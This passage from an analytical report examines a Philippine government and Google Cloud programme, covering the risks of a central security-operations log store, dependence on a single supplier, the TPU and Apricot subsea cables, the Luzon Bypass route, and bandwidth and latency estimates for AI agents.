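Putting many agencies' logs in one place creates an attractive target. Logs show which accounts have the most power, which servers hold the backups and when staff go home, though they usually don't contain the files themselves. They can also contain passwords, because people sometimes type them into the username box. An intruder in the NSOC could use this information to plan attacks on dozens of agencies, or could switch off the alerts that would reveal an attack.

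DICT has already faced this concern in practice. In September it began investigating a possible exposure of 410 files about 48 companies in an accreditation programme for cybersecurity assessors, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT probes exposure of files tied to cyber accreditation program* (2026). In May, after reports of unauthorised access to eGovPH, DICT's team reviewed the logs and found no verified breach of the core system, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT says no verified breach in eGov PH system* (2026).

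The main reply is that logs scattered across agencies are often less safe. An intruder who controls an agency's network can delete its local logs, but a copy at the NSOC would survive. Many agencies also can't afford to guard their own logs well. A central store seems worth the risk if DICT lets each analyst see only the logs of the agencies they cover, deletes old records on a schedule and has someone outside the NSOC monitor its administrators. EO 119's storage rules should also apply, because the logs are government data.

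Logs also reveal a lot about employees, such as when they work and whom they email. A minister could use them to find out who spoke to a journalist. Supporters of monitoring can fairly say that agencies already hold these records and could misuse them without the NSOC, but DICT should still publish a rule that limits the logs to security work. Leandro Angelo Aguirre, whom De Claro put in charge of cybersecurity in October, should know how to write one because he is a former deputy commissioner of the privacy regulator (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT chief names lawyer as cybersecurity usec amid reorganization* (2026)).

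Google's double role is harder to resolve. If agencies run their email, files and AI agents on Google's products and Google also supplies the monitoring, a flaw in Google's software could both let an intruder in and hide the intrusion. Google would also have a commercial reason to play down the failure.

Something similar happened with Microsoft in 2023, when Chinese hackers forged login credentials and read the email of senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's report on the intrusion (2024) found that the State Department detected the hackers before Microsoft did, with a rule its own staff had written. The department could see them only because it paid for a more expensive licence with extra logs. So a customer with full logs and its own analysts can catch intrusions that the supplier misses.

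Agencies have good reasons to use one supplier. Google knows its own products best, and it can warn customers about attacks it has seen elsewhere. An extra product adds another set of alerts and another contract, which a short-staffed team may not be able to manage. Google's software can also read logs from Microsoft and other companies, so agencies don't have to buy Google's office tools to join the alliance.

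The government has also sought other cyber monitoring. The budget department invited bids in 2025 for its own *Subscription to Cyber Security Operations Center (SOC)*. In April 2026 DICT signed an agreement with South Korea's development agency for a $25.6 million grant to set up a National Cyber Security Center over five years, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines and South Korea sign $25.6M deal* (2026). The centre is meant to monitor threats around the clock and respond to incidents, and DICT wants its monitoring system to keep running during disasters (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, South Korea start $25.6-M national cybersecurity center project* (2026)). This role seems very similar to the NSOC's, and DICT doesn't appear to have explained how the two will divide the work.

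Two centres could waste money and argue over who responds to the clerk's stolen password. But if the Korean-funded centre uses different software and gets its own copy of the logs from Google's products, it could check the supplier the NSOC depends on.

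## What do the subsea cables add?

The cables mainly add spare routes for when another cable breaks. AI agents need very little of the new capacity. If 200,000 public servants all spoke to an agent at once, they would use about 0.03% of what the TPU cable can carry. The cables may also make international data cheaper, but they can't help a school that has no connection to the nearest town.

### Two cables at different stages

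| | TPU | Apricot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Google | PLDT, NTT, Chunghwa Telecom, Google and Meta |
| Places it connects | Taiwan, the Philippines, Guam, California | Japan, Taiwan, Guam, the Philippines, Indonesia, Singapore |
| Philippine landing points | Claveria, in the far north of Luzon | Baler, on Luzon's east coast, and Digos, in Mindanao |
| Total capacity | Up to 260 terabits per second (Tbps) | About 211 Tbps |
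| Status in early December 2026 | In service since May | Partly in service, with completion due in 2027 |

A terabit is a trillion bits, so 260 Tbps is enough for about 50 million high-definition video streams at once.

The Japanese company NEC built TPU for Google. A branch of about 520 km connects the main cable to a station at Claveria owned by Globe's subsidiary Innove, according to the Daily Tribune's *Country among biggest gainer from NEC cable bid* (2026). A Google subsidiary notified the FCC, the US communications regulator, that the system went into service on 23 May 2026, according to *Section 1.767(a) Submarine Cable Landing Licenses, Modifications, and Assignments or Transfers* (2026). That was a year later than planned but a month before DICT and Google Cloud announced their programme.

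The TPU extension in their release almost certainly runs to the Northern Mariana Islands. *Investing $1 billion in digital connectivity to Japan* (Quigley, 2024) paired it with Proa, a new cable from the islands to Japan, and a link between Hawaii, the islands and Guam. The extension adds no landing point in the Philippines, though it could give Philippine traffic more routes to Japan and Hawaii. The Marianas gain most, because they had no international cable of their own. An undated CNMI government notice, *Google Pacific Connect Initiative*, welcomes the cables, but Google doesn't appear to have announced that the extension is finished.

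The release is more misleading about Apricot. Google Cloud wrote that the cable "serves as a resilient path" for the Philippines, as if it were already running there. In October 2025, Meta's *Introducing the Candle Subsea Cable* (2025) described Apricot as available between Japan, Taiwan and Guam, and listed the Philippines among its "future extensions". PLDT, the Philippine partner, has since laid the branches to Baler and Digos, but permit problems in Indonesia pushed the activation date from 2026 to 2027, according to Manila Bulletin's *PLDT targets 2027 completion for Apricot submarine cable system*. PLDT doesn't appear to have said that Apricot carries Philippine traffic yet.

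A cable's total capacity is also a poor guide to how much of it one country gets. Apricot's main cable has 12 fibre pairs (one fibre for each direction) of about 17.6 Tbps each. Inquirer's *PLDT sees Apricot subsea fiber optic cable online in 2027* reports that the cable would raise PLDT's international capacity by 33%, to more than 140 Tbps. That is about 35 Tbps more, the capacity of two of the 12 pairs.

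### Two cores in one fibre

An optical fibre is a glass strand about as thick as a hair. Light travels along a core in the middle, and the surrounding glass, called cladding, keeps it from escaping. An ordinary fibre has one core, while a multicore fibre has two or more in a strand of the same width, and each core carries its own signals.

Putting several cores in each fibre lets a manufacturer add capacity without making the cable thicker. NEC (2021) described a 17 mm cable that holds up to 32 fibres and can lie 8,000 metres deep. With four cores in each fibre, a 32-fibre cable has 128 light paths instead of 32.

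Adding cores lowers the cost per bit because much of a cable's cost is fixed. The owner has to survey the seabed, hire a ship and build landing stations however many cores the cable has. Suppose a cable costs $300 million, of which $200 million is for this sort of work and $100 million is for amplifiers and other equipment that each core needs. Doubling the cores raises the cost to $400 million for twice the capacity, so each bit costs a third less. Cores that are too close together leak light into each other, which limits how many will fit.

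The Daily Tribune reports that, of the 20 fibre pairs at Claveria, only the four to Taiwan use two-core fibre. The other 16 lead towards California. If so, the technology makes data cheaper to carry to Taiwan but not across the Pacific, although the release attributes this benefit to the whole cable. NEC plans to use two-core fibre throughout Petal, a 7,000 km cable between the United States and France, which would be a much better test of the savings.

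### The land route across Luzon

According to the Presidential Communications Office, the government launched the Luzon Bypass Infrastructure (LBI) project with Facebook, now Meta, in November 2017 to build a land route for international cables. That was about nine years before Google's June announcement. Many cables in the region run through the Luzon Strait, between the Philippines and Taiwan, where an earthquake in 2006 broke several at once and disrupted the internet across East Asia for weeks. A cable owner can avoid the strait by bringing traffic ashore at Baler, sending it 240 km overland to San Fernando on the west coast, and returning it to a subsea cable there.

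The Bases Conversion and Development Authority, a state body that redevelops former military bases, built the corridor, and DICT operates it. In return for using the route, Facebook agreed to give the government at least 2 Tbps of capacity on its own subsea cable, according to Inquirer's *Gov’t taps Facebook for internet infra plan*. Pacific Light, a cable listed in US licensing records, matches this description. It has planned landings in Aurora and La Union, and a Meta affiliate owns its Philippine branches (FCC). So the government's share of international capacity comes from a deal with Meta, not from either of the cables in the Google announcement.

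The government has been slow to use this share. Officials expected the route to open in 2019. In 2022 DICT promised it for 2023, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Luzon Bypass Infrastructure Project online by next year*. By 2025 DICT was using 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), a twentieth of the 2 Tbps, as InsiderPH's *BCDA, DICT to activate full 2Tbps Meta bandwidth for PH broadband plan* reported. The two agencies were preparing to activate the rest, but they don't appear to have announced doing so.

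DICT and Google Cloud wrote that linking TPU and Apricot with the LBI and commercial networks "can" create a robust ecosystem, which leaves open whether anyone has linked them. TPU lands in Claveria, more than 200 km from San Fernando, the nearer end of the LBI, so its traffic would need another land network to reach the LBI. Apricot would be much easier to connect because it lands in Baler, where the LBI begins.

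### From the landing station to a town hall

Suppose a clerk in a town hall in central Luzon asks the Gemini Enterprise app a question, and the answer comes from a data centre in the United States. The answer crosses the Pacific as pulses of light in a subsea cable and reaches the station at Baler. From there it travels along the LBI, where repeater stations about 50 km apart boost the signal. The National Fiber Backbone, the government's land network, then carries it to a connection point in the clerk's province.

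The last stretch, from that point to the town hall, is often the hardest, because somebody has to string fibre along the road or set up a radio link and then keep it working after storms. Inside the building, a router and a Wi-Fi access point deliver the answer to the clerk's laptop. If the town hall buys its internet from PLDT or Globe instead, the answer may never pass through the LBI or the government backbone.

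A break anywhere on this path can cut off the town hall, however many cables reach the coast. DICT has budgeted ₱39.9 million to lease a backup fibre route for the LBI for 12 months and close gaps in its connection to the backbone, according to Zapanta in *DICT to bolster Luzon bypass network*. The sum is modest, but DICT would have to budget it again every year to keep the lease.

A new law may help more with the last stretch of the network than either cable. Mendoza (2026), in *PTS'26*, describes a regulator's presentation of the Konektadong Pinoy Act, which aims to open data networks to more competition. A small provider could then connect a town that the big companies have ignored, if the service is profitable or subsidized by the government.

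### Air-laser links

The laser links in the release carry data as light, as fibre does, but through the air between two terminals, usually on masts or roofs. A crew can install a pair of terminals far faster than it can dig a trench for fibre, which makes the links attractive for crossing a river or reaching a nearby island.

DICT and Google Cloud didn't name the supplier or any place in the Philippines that uses it. The most likely supplier is Taara, which began inside Google's parent company, Alphabet, and became a separate business in 2025. Taara advertises links of up to 20 Gbps over up to 20 km. It has carried internet traffic across the Congo River between Brazzaville and Kinshasa, a gap of nearly 5 km.

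At 20 Gbps, one link could give 2,000 people 10 megabits per second (Mbps) each at the same time, which is plenty for a small town. But the terminals need a clear view of each other, and fog or very heavy rain can block the beam, so a town that relied on one link would need a radio or satellite backup during a typhoon.

### Do AI agents need this much capacity?

Google Cloud said it designed the TPU cable for the "continuous, high-bandwidth bi-directional streams of data" that AI services require. Even on generous assumptions, office agents need far less capacity than the cable provides.

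| What happens at the same time | Assumption for each person | Total traffic | Share of TPU's 260 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 public servants type to an agent | One exchange of 100 kilobytes a minute | 2.7 Gbps | 0.001% |
| 200,000 public servants upload documents | 50 megabytes an hour | 22 Gbps | 0.009% |
| 200,000 public servants speak to an agent | 400 kilobits per second, roughly uncompressed speech | 80 Gbps | 0.03% |
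| One million citizens speak to an agent | The same | 400 Gbps | 0.15% |

The voice figure is 200,000 people × 400 kilobits per second. They would never all talk at once, and compressed speech would need far less. The last row is closer to what might happen after a typhoon, and even that would fit within the government's 2 Tbps.

An agent can create a lot of traffic, for example by reading hundreds of websites about fertiliser prices, but that traffic runs between Google's servers and the websites. Only the request and the finished brief travel to and from the analyst's office. If Google runs the model in Singapore, they may not cross the Pacific.

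Video would use more bandwidth, but if each of the 200,000 staff shared live video with an agent at 4 Mbps, the total would be 800 Gbps, only 0.3% of TPU's capacity. Google has good reason to build large cables because it also carries YouTube, cloud backups and copies of data between its data centres. AI in general probably adds to that demand, but the Philippine programme would add very little.

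The office's own internet connection is a much tighter limit, and a larger subsea cable wouldn't make it faster. At 100 Mbps, a city would need about 22 hours to upload one terabyte of scanned permit files, if nobody else used the line.

### How long does a question take to cross the Pacific?

Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Claveria and Eureka, the cable's landing point in California, are about 10,600 km apart by the shortest path over the globe. Cables rarely follow that path exactly, so 12,000 km is a fair assumption for the route:

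round trip = 2 × 12,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.12 seconds

Figures for another cable suggest that this is about right. *New subsea cable connecting SE Asia and US to start commercial traffic* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports that Bifrost has a round trip of under 0.165 seconds between Singapore and the United States. The same formula gives a route of under 16,500 km, which is plausible for the longer distance.

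Someone who types a question won't notice 0.12 seconds, because the model usually takes much longer to write its answer. It matters a little more in speech. People normally leave only about 0.2 seconds between turns, so each extra tenth of a second makes a voice agent feel slower.

The delay can add up when an agent fetches records one after another. If the agent runs in California and makes 20 such requests to a permit database in Manila, it waits 2.4 seconds for the network. From Singapore, over a cable of perhaps 3,000 km, the same requests would take 0.6 seconds. The choice of data centre therefore affects speed more than the choice of cable does. Extra capacity shortens the wait only where the existing route is congested.

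### When a cable breaks

The benefit with the best evidence is resilience, because carriers can move traffic to other cables when one fails. In early October 2026, a disruption on a cable between the Philippines and Singapore affected several major websites and companies. Newsbytes.PH's *Internet services normalize after PH-Singapore cable cut* (2026) reported on 4 October that PLDT's and Globe's services were back to normal and that a third carrier, Converge, had rerouted its traffic through other cables.

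The same incident shows that the country could already cope with losing one cable. Nobody appears to have reported whether TPU helped. New routes matter more if several cables fail together. Most older landing stations are in the west, in Batangas, Cavite and La Union, so one disaster or attack could affect more than one of them. After the October disruption, Fernando Contreras Jr., a former head of an internet industry group, called for more cables and for landing stations spread over a wider area (Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs more undersea cables, not just faster Internet* (2026)).

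TPU and Apricot suit that advice well. Claveria is on the north coast, Baler is on the east and Digos is in the south. Apricot also avoids both the earthquake-prone Luzon Strait and the disputed West Philippine Sea, according to Telecom Review Asia's *PLDT Expands International Capacity with Apricot Cable System*. TPU's link to Taiwan crosses the strait, which exposes it to earthquakes and any conflict over Taiwan, but its route to California leads away from the strait.

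Other companies are adding routes too, so Google isn't responsible for all of the improvement. Converge began using the Bifrost cable through Davao in October 2025, according to InsiderPH's *Converge ICT lights up first direct US subsea link through Bifrost system* (2025). Globe is investing in three more cables, according to Pham's *Globe invests in three subsea cables to strengthen Philippine connectivity*.

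A carrier can reroute traffic only onto cables where it has capacity or can get it quickly. DICT could ask the carriers that serve government offices which cables they would use if their main one failed. More cables also don't help with failures on land, such as the overloaded servers that caused eGovPH's trouble in April.

### Cheaper data and more free Wi-Fi

Lower prices are plausible, but DICT and Google Cloud gave no figures. TPU is a private cable, mainly for Google's own traffic. Google may sell bulk capacity to wholesale and business customers on terms it negotiates case by case, according to the trade publication SubTel Forum. A town hall can't buy this capacity directly, and Google doesn't have to pass on its savings to the carriers that do.

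Competition should push the price of international data down anyway. Candle, a cable that Meta expects to connect the Philippines to five other Asian countries in 2028, will carry up to 570 Tbps, more than TPU and Apricot combined. But international data is only one part of the cost of an internet connection. A rural school also needs a line, equipment and somebody to repair them. If international data made up 20% of the cost of serving the school and its price fell by half, the total cost would fall by 10%.

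The claim about free Wi-Fi is the weakest. Free Wi-Fi for All is a government programme providing internet access in schools, hospitals and other public places. Google Cloud wrote that the new links allow DICT to put its network resources towards more of these sites. The release doesn't give the current number of sites, a target or a date, or explain which DICT expense the cables would reduce. DICT isn't known to be paying for either cable, and it already had far more international capacity than it was using.

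The Philippines has more than 45,000 public schools. The 1.9 Tbps that DICT had not activated in 2025 would give 45,000 schools about 42 Mbps each at once. To deliver it, DICT needs money for land networks, access points, electricity and repairs, and would need that money whether or not Google had built any cables.
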